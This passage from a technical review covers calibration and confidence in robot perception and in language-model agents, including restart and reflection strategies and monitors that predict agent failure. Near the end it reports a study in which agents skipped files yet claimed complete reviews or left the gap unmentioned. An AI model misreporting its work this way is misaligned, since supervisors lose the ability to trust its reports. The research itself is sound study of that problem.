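| Random forest | 0.69 |
| Support vector machine, non-linear | 0.51 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.47 |
| LogitBoost | 0.02 |

LogitBoost's figure corresponds to about 99.8% confidence in a label that was always wrong. The classifiers were least uncertain about the speed-limit sign, probably because it looks like the "no lorries" sign. Even a Gaussian process's uncertainty stays low if the unfamiliar object resembles a familiar one.

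The classifiers also had to detect traffic lights, pedestrians and cars. Most of the Gaussian processes' mistakes had high uncertainty, so a robot that ignored uncertain labels would have avoided many of those mistakes, but it would also have ignored more correct labels than with the other methods. The random forest's labels were nearly all uncertain, whether right or wrong.

### Stopping or driving on

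To test decisions, Grimmett and colleagues gave an imaginary robot the choice of stopping or driving on. A needless stop had a loss of 1, and driving on when there was something to stop for had a loss of C, which they varied from 1 to 10 million. If the classifier gives probability p to an object being there, the robot should drive on when pC < 1 − p, or

p < 1/(1 + C).

The threshold is 50% when C is 1, 25% when C is 3 and about 0.1% when C is 1,000. At the highest setting, the robot should drive on only if the probability of an object is below one in ten million.

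The paper concluded that classifiers that average over many boundaries make better decisions and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents. A corrigendum later withdrew this conclusion. A limit in the calibration software had prevented the support vector machines from producing probabilities between about one in a million and 0.25%, and some that belonged in this range came out below one in a million. With C at 1,000, a robot should stop if the probability is 0.2%, but with the faulty number it drove on.

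When the researchers removed the limit, the support vector machines made better decisions, especially the non-linear one. The averaging classifiers still seemed slightly more introspective, but this no longer led to consistently better decisions. None of the useful classifiers avoided catastrophic errors on all three sets of pictures, and the random forest avoided them only because it was uncertain about everything.

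The corrigendum kept the claim that introspection matters in principle and supported it with two simulated classifiers, each wrong 25% of the time. One reported high uncertainty when it was wrong, while the other was equally likely to be wrong whatever uncertainty it reported. The first had the same or a lower total loss at every value of C. But the two differ in both calibration and discrimination. Recalibrating the worse one would only make it report 75% confidence every time.

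All of these decisions were one-shot, because the classifiers judged separate pictures. The paper also recommends introspection for robots that label objects on a map, but its tests didn't involve building maps. The largest test set had 24,000 pictures, far too few to check a probability of one in ten million.

### Predicting failure along a route

A vehicle that drives the same route repeatedly can learn where its detector fails without relying on the detector's own confidence. *Fit for Purpose?* (Gurău, Tong and Posner) and *Learn from experience* (Gurău, Rao and colleagues, 2017), both from Oxford, tested this with a car that drove a route in Milton Keynes eight times over six months and recorded about 70,000 images. A laser-based detector was the reference for checking whether the camera-based one had found the pedestrians correctly.

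Suppose k of the n detections recorded at a place were right, counting missed pedestrians as wrong. If every success rate θ was equally likely at first, θ now has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. The method treats the detector as failing if θ is at or below a limit τ, and F is the probability of this. If a missed failure is c times as bad as a needless handover, the car should drive itself when

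F < 1/(1 + c).

If seven out of ten detections are correct and τ = 0.6, F is 30%. The car drives itself if missing a failure is as bad as handing over unnecessarily, but hands over to a person if missing a failure is three times as bad.

One version of the method used all records from nearby places. The other used only those whose images also looked similar, so a night drive would draw mainly on earlier night drives. The table gives results as percentages of all images, for τ = 0.6 and with all mistakes treated as equally bad. The rows for fixed policies can be calculated from the other figures.

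| Detector | Who drives | Needless handovers | Missed failures | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Decided by location | 51.4 | 1.4 | 52.8 |
| Older | Decided by location and appearance | 27.7 | 12.4 | 40.0 |
| Older | Always the car | 0 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Older | Always a person | 56.6 | 0 | 56.6 |
| Newer (MS-CNN) | Decided by location | 39.7 | 6.9 | 46.5 |
| Newer (MS-CNN) | Decided by location and appearance | 30.7 | 14.1 | 44.8 |
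| Newer (MS-CNN) | Always the car | 0 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Newer (MS-CNN) | Always a person | 49.4 | 0 | 49.4 |

The gain over the best fixed policy was only a few percentage points, and with the older detector, the location-only version did worse than always letting the car drive. Other values of τ gave better results. When the car drove itself on half of the route, the 2016 study by Gurău and colleagues found mistakes on 33.2% of images with appearance matching and 37.5% without it. The records therefore contained useful information about where the detector would fail.

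F, however, was not a calibrated probability of the mistakes that the researchers counted. When a missed failure was counted as three times as bad as a needless handover, appearance matching with the newer detector led to needless handovers on 38.6% of images and missed failures on 7.4%, for a total loss of 60.7 per 100 images. Always leaving a person in charge would have lost 49.4. If F had been calibrated, acting on it could not have been worse on average than ignoring it.

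This is probably because F concerns the success rate of single detections, while one false detection made the whole image count as a failure. If each detection is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, about half of the images with three pedestrians contain an error.

Gurău and colleagues describe their method as one-shot decision theory, and they applied it separately to each image from a recorded drive. In one setting, control switched between the driver and the car every meter on average. They cite research showing that a driver can need up to 15 seconds to resume control, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 200 meters in that time. A usable system would have to include a penalty for switching, which depends on whether the driver or the car is already in control.

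One advantage of the location records is that a planner can use them before the car sets out. If the detector repeatedly mistakes a bicycle rack for a pedestrian, the planner can count that against routes that pass the rack. The researchers didn't compare their records with the detector's own confidence. They considered a fair comparison difficult without changing both methods, because the detector's confidence applies to single detections instead of whole images.

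### Searching for an object

In *Perception Matters* (Prasanna, Honerkamp and colleagues, 2024), the classifier's errors affected what happened next. A simulated robot had to find an object of a given kind in a scanned home and announce when it had done so. It succeeded if it stopped within a meter of the object, at a place from which the object was visible. A false announcement ended the search, so the robot could not recover from it.

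The robot's segmentation network gives every pixel a probability for each kind of object. The researchers calibrated two of these networks by temperature scaling on labeled pictures of similar homes. This cut the ECE of EMSANet from 26% to 5% and that of Segformer by only one percentage point. But in both networks, normalized entropy became a much better guide to accuracy.

The robot combined its views in a map of cells measuring 3 by 3 centimeters. If view n gives a cell the list of probabilities pₙ, with normalized entropy uₙ, the map stores

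p = Σₙ (pₙ/uₙ) / Σₙ (1/uₙ).

Views with less uncertainty get more weight. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and one view gives the target 90% while another gives it 50%. The entropies are 0.47 and 1, so the combined probability is 77%, compared with 70% for a plain average. The robot reports finding the target when the map shows it within a meter and the entropy of its cell is below 0.4. With two possible labels, this requires a probability of at least about 92%.

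The researchers tested each method on a fixed path to the target, so that every method saw the same pictures, and then with a learned search policy whose movements depended on the map. The table shows success rates in percent. The methods that count detections don't use calibrated probabilities or the entropy rule.

| Method | Calibrated | Entropy rule | EMSANet, fixed path | EMSANet, learned search | Segformer, fixed path | Segformer, learned search |
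|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest view only | No | No | 30.1 | 15.8 | 41.9 | 33.0 |
| Share of views with a detection | No | No | 69.2 | 48.3 | 54.6 | 50.4 |
| Detection count that fades | No | No | 67.8 | 48.4 | 66.0 | 54.3 |
| Plain average | Yes | No | 44.7 | 28.5 | 53.1 | 42.8 |
| Plain average | No | Yes | 47.9 | 32.2 | 52.9 | 44.9 |
| Plain average | Yes | Yes | 73.8 | 55.6 | 65.8 | 51.9 |
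| Weighted average | Yes | Yes | 74.9 | 56.4 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| Perfect perception | – | – | 99.2 | 75.0 | 99.2 | 75.0 |

Calibration made a large difference for a robot that already averages its views and uses the entropy rule. With EMSANet, it raised success by 25.9 percentage points on the fixed path and 23.4 points in the learned search. It also made the robot more cautious about announcing a find, the one decision it couldn't undo. On the fixed path, false announcements fell from 48.2% to 8.5% of episodes, while failures to announce a find rose from 3.9% to 17.7%.

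Some of this gain might have been possible without calibration. An overconfident network's predictions have low entropy almost everywhere, so a limit of 0.4 rarely stops a false announcement. A stricter limit might have worked better with the uncalibrated probabilities, but the paper gives only this one.

But moving the limit can't fully replace calibration when a robot combines several views, because temperature scaling can change the order of averaged reports even though it preserves the order of single yes-or-no reports. Suppose the classifier gives the target a probability of 99.9% from one view and 20% from each of two others. The average is 47%, so the map doesn't show the target. If the raw scores are divided by a temperature of 3, the reports become 91%, 39% and 39%. The average rises to 56%, and the map now shows the target.

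The simple counting methods also did well without calibrated probabilities. With EMSANet, the best calibrated method beat the best counting method by 5.7 points on the fixed path and 8.0 points in the learned search. With Segformer, it was 4.4 points ahead on the fixed path but 1.4 points behind in the learned search. Most of the improvement over using only the latest view therefore came from combining evidence over time, which doesn't require calibration, and calibration usually added a smaller gain.

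### Driving with other cars missing from view

The search policy in that study had learned with perfect perception and never received the map's uncertainty as an input. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze et al., 2025) gave a learning agent this kind of information. The agent drove a simulated car 150 meters along a straight road behind two cars that braked periodically. It could accelerate or brake but not steer.

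The agent saw a simplified picture of the road from above, along with figures such as its own speed. At step t, its reward for progress was

(3 + 2(1 − t/7,500)) · v,

where v is how much closer it got to the end of the route in that step. Early progress therefore earned more. Finishing added 100, and the agent lost 50 if it crashed, ran out of time after 7,500 steps or failed to set off soon enough.

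The researchers imitated a faulty classifier by deleting cars from the picture. They removed the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or all the other cars. In mixed runs, the view changed at random among these four faults and a correct picture every 50 to 400 steps.

In the study's four scenarios, the agent's view is either correct or faulty, and the agent either receives notice of a fault or doesn't. The researchers trained agents in three scenarios and reserved the fourth, a correct view with notice of a fault, for testing. The uninformed and informed agents both trained on mixed runs, but only the informed one received a code identifying the current fault. The table shows the percentage of 60 test runs that each agent finished. The paper gives some of these rates directly and the others as differences between agents.

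| What was missing in the test | Trained with a correct view | Trained with faults, uninformed | Trained with faults, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 70 | 60 |
| Nearest car ahead | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Both cars ahead | 0 | 10 | 1.7 |
| All other cars | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0 | 58.3 | 33.3 |

The agent trained with a correct view always crashed into the car in front when that car was missing from the picture. Training with faults made the uninformed agent drive defensively. In mixed runs, it braked 70% of the time and stayed an average of 38 meters behind the car in front. When all other cars were missing from the picture, it braked 95% of the time and usually ran out of time.

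The informed agent braked less (57% of the time in mixed runs) and kept an average distance of 29 meters. It adjusted to the current fault, though with a delay. In one run, it narrowed the gap after receiving information that its view was correct, then slowly widened it when the cars ahead disappeared from its view. When only the car behind was missing from its view, it followed at 10 to 15 meters, close to the 5 to 12 meters that human drivers kept with a correct view.

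The informed agent finished fewer runs in every test, according to the appendix, despite the abstract's claim that it generally finished its task faster while accounting for risks. In mixed runs, its completion rate was 25 percentage points lower and its total reward was 16% lower, so it didn't trade completed runs for something else that its training rewarded.

In principle, extra information can't make an agent's best policy worse, because the agent could learn to ignore it. The poor result must therefore come from training. The researchers tested one selected policy of each kind, and repeated training runs often produce agents of different quality, so the 25-point difference may be partly chance.

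The notice was also of limited use because it identified which car was missing but not where that car was. The agent chose its action from the current observation alone, so it couldn't remember where the car had been before it disappeared. Slowing down was often the only safe response, and the uninformed agent had already learned to do that.

Grabowsky and colleagues gave the agent the exact fault rather than a probability that a fault had occurred. No estimate could contain more information, so an ideal learner would gain at least as much from the exact fault as from any estimate. The trained agent gained less from it than an ideal learner would have, but it would be surprising if the same training led an agent to gain more from an uncertain estimate.

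### Giving confidence scores to a learning agent

In a 2025 thesis, *Uncertainty-Aware Perception for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Vath tested real confidence scores by calibrating a small object detector, YOLO11n, and got a more encouraging result. A single correction for all kinds of object helped little, but a separate correction for each kind reduced the ECE without making the detector less accurate.

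Vath then trained an agent in a simulated 3D world with the calibrated confidence scores as an extra input. It succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 33% for a baseline agent. It also learned to approach obstacles that had low confidence scores to check what they were. This is a sequential use of confidence, because approaching an obstacle changes the detector's next input.

The reported comparison can't show whether calibration caused the improvement. An agent that trains with raw scores can learn from its rewards how much to trust a score of 0.9, just as an engineer can use past outcomes to adjust a threshold. Isolating the effect of calibration would require a third agent trained with uncalibrated scores from the same detector. Calibration would probably matter more if engineers replaced the detector after training, because a score of 0.9 from a new calibrated detector would still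 mean what the agent had learned.

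## Whether language-model agents can foresee failure during a task

A language-model agent partway through a task must decide whether to continue, start again or ask for help. That choice depends on how the whole attempt is likely to end, so the agent needs task confidence rather than the confidence in camera images that the robots in the last section needed.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

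In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected such estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software. The tasks average 107 changed lines across about four files. The models were GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors.

For each task, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the copy could read the code but not run it. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the attempt so far. Afterwards it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In one variant, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number. The table shows average confidence and AUROC. The paper gives some confidence figures only as differences from the success rate.

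| When | GPT: confidence | GPT: AUROC | Gemini: confidence | Gemini: AUROC | Claude: confidence | Claude: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 25% through | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| 50% through | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 75% through | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
| Afterwards | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
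| Afterwards, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |
| Actual success rate | 35% | – | 22% | – | 27% | – |

GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a 73% success rate for its finished patches, but only 35% succeeded. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts put it below 30%.

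Confidence fell during the attempt on 71% of tasks with GPT and 97% with Claude. A fall in confidence was a poor warning of failure, because it was about as common in attempts that succeeded. Average confidence differed by no more than five percentage points between successes and failures at every stage. With Claude, confidence fell slightly more in the successes (46 points) than in the failures (38 points).

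Claude's calibration also improved while its discrimination worsened. Between the first and second checkpoints, its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 because its average confidence came closer to the true success rate, but its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Someone who looked only at the ECE would have thought the estimates were becoming more useful.

All three models ranked tasks by their chance of success slightly better before the work began than after seeing the patch. The differences could be due to chance, since there were only 100 tasks and Gemini succeeded on only 22. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, a model gave a task involving a browser's dark mode setting a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an internal name it couldn't look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

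Looking for bugs improved calibration for every model. GPT's calibration improved only because its confidence fell in general, by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that didn't. Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on faulty ones. A supervisor would want the larger drop on faulty patches, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Acting on doubt during the task

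Weak estimates might still be worth acting on if checking again takes little effort. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) built an agent around this idea in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. At every step, the agent gives an action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short explanation of its doubts. The method uses these in two ways.

The agent's memory stores its confidence and explanation with each past action. If the agent wrote at step 3 that it wasn't sure which drawer it had opened, it can still read that at step 10, whereas an ordinary agent would see only that it had opened a drawer.

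If confidence falls below a threshold, the agent also reflects before acting. It discards the proposed action and generates three alternatives, with instructions to address the doubts it has just described. Each alternative can go through up to three rounds of revision. The agent then scores each distinct action a by

S(a) = (1/N) Σₖ cₖ · 1[aₖ = a],

where N is the number of alternatives, cₖ is the confidence in alternative k, and the last factor is 1 if alternative k is the action a and 0 otherwise. Suppose two alternatives are to open the fridge, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, and the third is to go to the sink, with 0.95. The fridge scores 0.57 and the sink 0.32, so the agent opens the fridge.

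The table shows results on 140 household tasks (ALFWorld) and 140 shopping tasks (WebShop). The ECE compares the confidence at the last step with the outcome of the task.

| Method | ALFWorld: success | ALFWorld: ECE | WebShop: success | WebShop: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 0.306 | 29.3% | 0.335 |
| Double-checking every action | 66.4% | 0.264 | 33.4% | 0.310 |
| Vote among six samples at every step | 69.5% | 0.185 | 37.1% | 0.225 |
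| Remembered doubts only | 65.7% | 0.109 | 31.4% | 0.185 |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 0.205 | 38.6% | 0.209 |
| Remembered doubts and reflection | 74.3% | 0.174 | 42.9% | 0.188 |

Remembering doubts gave the best calibration in both environments but raised success by only 2.1 points. Reflection produced most of the gain in success, though calibration was worse with it. On these tasks, better-calibrated confidence did little to raise success unless the agent acted on it.

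The paper's breakdown of the 140 household tasks shows where the gain came from. The full method solved 20 of the 51 tasks that the ordinary agent had failed, but failed 5 of the 89 that the ordinary agent had solved. In one of these five, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk. Low confidence then triggered reflection, which raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, and the agent searched a drawer until it ran out of steps.

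It's less clear that confidence picked the right moments to reflect. In a test with a short memory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 increased success from 72.9% to 88.6%, but it also increased the share of steps that triggered reflection from 46.5% to 85.5%, so at the higher threshold the agent was hardly selecting steps. A comparison with an agent that reflects equally often at random steps would show how much the confidence reports contribute, but the published baselines don't include one. The closest baseline votes at every step, and the full method completed about seven more of the 140 household tasks than it did.

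Reflection can also make an agent more confident in a wrong plan, which Zhang and colleagues call "delusional confirmation". An agent facing a task it can't solve starts with low confidence, say 0.5, then produces a convincing explanation for a plan that won't work and reports 0.9. Confidence often rose more during reflection in failed attempts than in successful ones, partly because confidence in successful attempts usually started high and had little room to rise.

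The procedure itself pushes confidence up, because the agent keeps revising until its confidence passes the threshold, and the scoring favors the alternatives with the highest confidence. Depending on the settings, confidence rose in 91.5% to 99.5% of reflections, so a rise is very weak evidence that the new plan is better. Planning agents that choose the best-looking plan have the same problem. A supervisor who reads only the confidence after reflection misses the warning given by the low confidence before it.

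### Confidence on long research tasks

Li and colleagues examined whether an agent's confidence halfway through a run is informative enough to act on. They used 646 questions: 200 from BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searches for obscure facts; all 289 from its Chinese counterpart; and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, attempted each question eight times with up to 80 searches and page visits.

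Verbal confidence was the best signal throughout. Its AUROC was 0.60 halfway through the task, still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, and 0.85 at the end, with most of the rise coming at the last step. A model fitted to five signals at once did no better than verbal confidence alone. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62.

Calibration improved much less than ranking. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%, with an ECE of 0.46. At the end, average confidence was 65% and the ECE was 0.34. Both ECEs equal the gap between average confidence and the success rate, which happens only if agents were overconfident on average in every confidence bin. A pooled score such as TC-ECE would not show the change between the two points.

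Li and colleagues illustrate path switching with a question about a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The agent's confidence was 70% and then 65% as it searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, 60% when it switched to headmasters whose pupils won a Nobel Prize, and 55% when it combined the clues. The combined search led it to Francis L. Bartels. Its confidence rose to 85% on his Wikipedia page and 95% when it confirmed the answer. A rule that interrupted the agent whenever its confidence fell below 60% would have interrupted the search that found him.

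Such switches are common. A search for phrases like "let me try a different approach" found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. In a check against 200 hand-labeled runs, almost every switch the search detected was real, but it missed about a quarter of the actual switches, so the true numbers are higher.

Confidence also became more informative after the last switch. To check whether difficulty explained this, the researchers divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into three groups by how often it solved them. Between just before the last switch and five steps after it, AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

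This supports the explanation but doesn't rule out another. Five steps after its last switch, an agent is also five steps nearer the end of the task, and it would have more evidence by then even if it hadn't switched. The pattern also can't help an agent during a task, because the last switch can only be identified once the task is over.

In the main experiments, the agents reported step confidence, which is how likely they thought the next search was to return useful information. Two other prompts, tested with one model on two benchmarks, asked for the chance that continuing on the current path would lead to the right answer. AUROC followed the same pattern with all three prompts.

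But even these two prompts leave out the possibility of changing path. An agent may be right that its current path has a 20% chance of success and still be likely to succeed by another. The low halfway figures therefore partly reflect a mismatch between what the agents estimated and what the researchers scored. The mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation, because the untrained agents in Hathidara's experiments estimated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed, and their estimates were also near chance.

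### Why recalibration can't repair weak ranking

Recalibration seems the obvious remedy for an ECE of 0.46, and an invented example with similar numbers shows what it would achieve. Suppose 310 of 1,000 half-finished runs will succeed. The agent reports 80% confidence on 462 runs, of which 186 will succeed, and 75% on the other 538, of which 124 will succeed. Its average confidence is 77% and its AUROC is 0.60.

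Recalibration replaces 80% with 40% and 75% with 23%, the true success rates of the two groups. The ECE falls from 0.46 to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.60 because each group contains the same runs as before. A supervisor who steps in whenever confidence is below 50% would go from stopping no runs to stopping all of them. If she lowers the threshold to 30%, she stops 414 runs that would have failed and 124 that would have succeeded. Those 124 are 40% of all the successes, and assigning the two groups different confidence values cannot separate them from the failures in their group.

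Kaddour and colleagues found the same thing with real estimates. Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates for finished patches from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when the model looked for bugs. But the AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the recalibrated estimates must stay fairly close to the average success rate of 35%.

Recalibration would still help the supervisor, because she would learn how little she can infer from the reports. She would leave a run alone if she believed a report of 75%, but if she knows it means a 23% chance of success, she can compare that with the chance that a fresh attempt or a human would do better. To predict which runs will fail, however, she needs other information about each run, such as a test result or an independent check.

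### Restarting after a finished attempt

Li and colleagues compared two ways of using confidence, testing each with two models on all three research benchmarks. One was Zhang and colleagues' method, with the agent reflecting whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The other, BrowseConf-Neg, uses the agent's confidence only after it has finished. If that final confidence is below 90%, the agent starts again from scratch and is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten attempts.

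In every combination, restarting was more accurate than reflection for a similar number of steps, and its accuracy kept rising with each further attempt. One reason is that confidence predicts failure better at the end of a run than during it. The next table applies the study's average detection rates to 1,000 runs, of which 620 fail. A run is flagged if its confidence is below the threshold.

| When | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
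|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 384 of 620 | 181 of 380 |
| At the end | 90% | 471 of 620 | 64 of 380 |

A supervisor who acted on every flag halfway through a task would disturb nearly half of the runs that were going to succeed. If she acted on the flags at the end instead, she would disturb about a sixth of those runs and catch more failures.

Another reason is that these agents already change direction when a search goes badly. Telling them to think again therefore adds little and may pull them away from a path that was about to work, whereas a restart does not interfere with any part of the attempt.

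False alarms still do some harm, because the agent is told that a correct answer was probably wrong. Li and colleagues also don't report what happens if agents make several attempts regardless of their confidence, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from confidence and how much from trying again. Restarting is also easy here because searching the web changes nothing, whereas an agent that has emailed a customer can't take the email back by starting again.

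### Tasks where actions leave lasting changes

Confidence midway through a run did better on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The table gives the AUROC of verbal confidence at different points in a run.

| Model | 20% through | 50% through | 70% through | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
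| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

On the research questions, GLM-4.7's midway figures were between 0.56 and 0.62. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because commands have lasting effects. If an agent overwrites a configuration file, every later command runs with the new file, so the agent can't drop the mistake as easily as a bad search. Its confidence after the mistake is therefore still about the situation that will decide the outcome. Agents also changed direction in only 50% of TerminalBench runs, compared with 87% of BrowseComp runs.

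If this is right, confidence gives more warning in tasks where warnings are most useful, because lasting changes also make errors unrecoverable. But two results give reason to doubt this explanation. Kaddour and colleagues' agents also made lasting changes to code, and their AUROC midway through was between 0.49 and 0.64. On TerminalBench, AUROC was already 0.66 to 0.76 a fifth of the way through, when many agents had probably changed very little. A simpler explanation for those early figures is that the agents could tell hard tasks from easy ones.

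### Hard tasks and failing attempts

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how well a forecaster can score using task difficulty alone. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A forecaster that never looks at the attempts, and gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance, has an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, its forecasts are all the same, so its AUROC is 0.50.

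The usual AUROC rewards this because it compares every success with every failure, and nearly all of these pairs involve different tasks. If agents attempt each of 89 tasks equally often, at most one pair in 89 compares two attempts at the same task. In the larger collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, fewer than 0.07% of pairs did.

This distinction affects whether an agent should restart. In the invented example, 23% of lower-confidence runs succeeded, compared with 31% of all runs. If the lower-confidence runs succeeded less often only because their questions were harder, a fresh attempt at one of those questions would also succeed 23% of the time, and restarting would gain nothing. If all questions were equally hard, a fresh attempt would succeed 31% of the time, and restarting the 538 lower-confidence runs would add about 43 successes.

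Most of the evidence suggests that failure is hard to foresee during a task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, early predictions had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty for three older Llama 3 models, but stayed near 0.50 for the stronger Qwen3-Coder. Across 17 models on another benchmark, failures were harder to predict for more capable models.

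These predictions came from outside monitors that read the record of a run or the model's internal state, not from the agents' reported confidence. An agent could in principle have information that its monitors lack. Yet training on outcomes taught Hathidara's agent to predict which tasks it would fail, while barely improving its predictions of which attempts would fail.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that placing checkpoints at a set fraction of each run, as is usual, can overstate how well a monitor foresees failure. A checkpoint 25% of the way through a run comes later in a long run than in a short one, so its position reveals how long the run will be, which nobody knows at the time. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at such checkpoints and 0.57 at a fixed turn, after seeing a similar amount of work. Both Kaddour and colleagues and Li and colleagues placed their checkpoints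 this way, so their midway figures may be too high.

In replays of recorded runs with a fixed budget of computation, stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only if the simulated monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84, or 0.93 with a smaller budget. Knowing which tasks are hard was much more useful. With a budget of two million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), an agent solved 162 tasks when it chose them by their token use and by another model's success on them, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. The replay gave the choosing agent each task's true average token use, so a real system would gain somewhat less.

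### Restarting before the end

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested restarts in the middle of a run, using records of 147,002 attempts at programming tasks by four combinations of model and software. After 20,000 tokens, the AUROC for distinguishing failing from successful attempts at the same task was about 0.50, which is chance level, even for a small language model trained to detect failing attempts. In the largest collection, 88% of the runs still active at that point had already run a test and 33% had edited code, so the result was not due to agents having barely begun.

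The researchers then replayed the records with a single token limit covering both the original run and any restart. With 75,000 tokens in total, an agent that restarts after 20,000 has 55,000 left and has to explore the code again. For one combination of model and software, letting every run continue solved 28.7% of tasks and used an average of 68,100 tokens. Restarting the half of the active runs with the lowest predicted success solved 20.7% and used an average of 69,900. Continuing was better than restarting in 216 of 224 settings and tied in seven. In the remaining setting, restarting solved less than 0.01 percentage points more tasks and used slightly more tokens.

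A monitor can look useful in such a test if the comparison is poor. In the same example, restarting the runs that the monitor scored lowest gave a solve rate 2.0 percentage points higher than restarting the same number at random. Of this gain, 1.7 points came from restarting more often on hard tasks, where a restart was less likely to discard a run that would have succeeded, and 0.2 points came from picking the weaker attempts at a given task.

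This is consistent with the result for research questions. BrowseConf-Neg restarts only after an attempt has finished, when confidence is much more informative, and each new attempt can run to the end. A restart during a run relies on weak signals and discards work that may have been good.

Srinivasan and colleagues cite an experiment with a system called FailFast–RestartSmart, which uses an alarm to stop doubtful runs and passes their code edits to the next attempt. With Qwen3.6-27B and a fairly sensitive alarm, the system raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting with the same alarm but without the edits reached only 66.8%, so the gain over restarting from scratch came from the saved edits.

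### More recent models

Evidence on more recent models mostly concerns finished work. *AgentTime* (2026) had agents estimate their own scores on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and their estimates had little relation to their actual scores on each task. In a second experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%.

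Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. It estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. A supervisor who had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's estimates would increase the error by doing the same with Opus 5. Corrections for overconfidence therefore need checking whenever the model changes, and both companies have since released newer models.

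Restarting after a low final confidence also depends on agents noticing and reporting what they have left undone. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. The study didn't measure confidence as a probability, but a supervisor who relied on these final reports would have accepted many reviews that should have been sent back. The supervisor could instead check the log of each run, which records the files the agent opened.

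## Using confidence to decide whether to gather evidence, ask for help or stop

An agent that doubts its work can look for more evidence, ask for help, start again or give up. Its confidence measures how likely it is to succeed as things stand, but the right choice depends on how much each of these actions would improve the result.

### What another look is worth

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a fork where exactly one of two alleys is open, and it has a well-calibrated confidence of 60% that the left one is open. Choosing the open alley earns 1 and choosing the blocked one earns 0. The robot can take another picture first, which deducts 0.15.

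At one fork, a parked van hides part of the view. If the robot rolls forward a meter, the new picture will show the correct alley 95% of the time, whichever one is open. At another fork there is thick fog, and a new picture will show the same fog.

The value of information is the expected gain from observing something before choosing, compared with choosing now. If U(a) is the payoff from action a and o is the observation, it equals

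E[maxₐ E(U(a) | o)] − maxₐ E(U(a)).

Behind the van, the picture's value is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, so the robot gains 0.20 after subtracting the 0.15 for taking it. In the fog, the picture can't change the robot's choice, so its value is zero and the robot loses 0.15 by taking it.

A rule based on confidence has to treat the two forks alike, because the robot reports 60% at both. If the forks are equally common, always looking earns 0.625 on average, never looking earns 0.60, and looking only behind the van earns 0.70. Recalibration can't recover the difference, because the reports are already calibrated.

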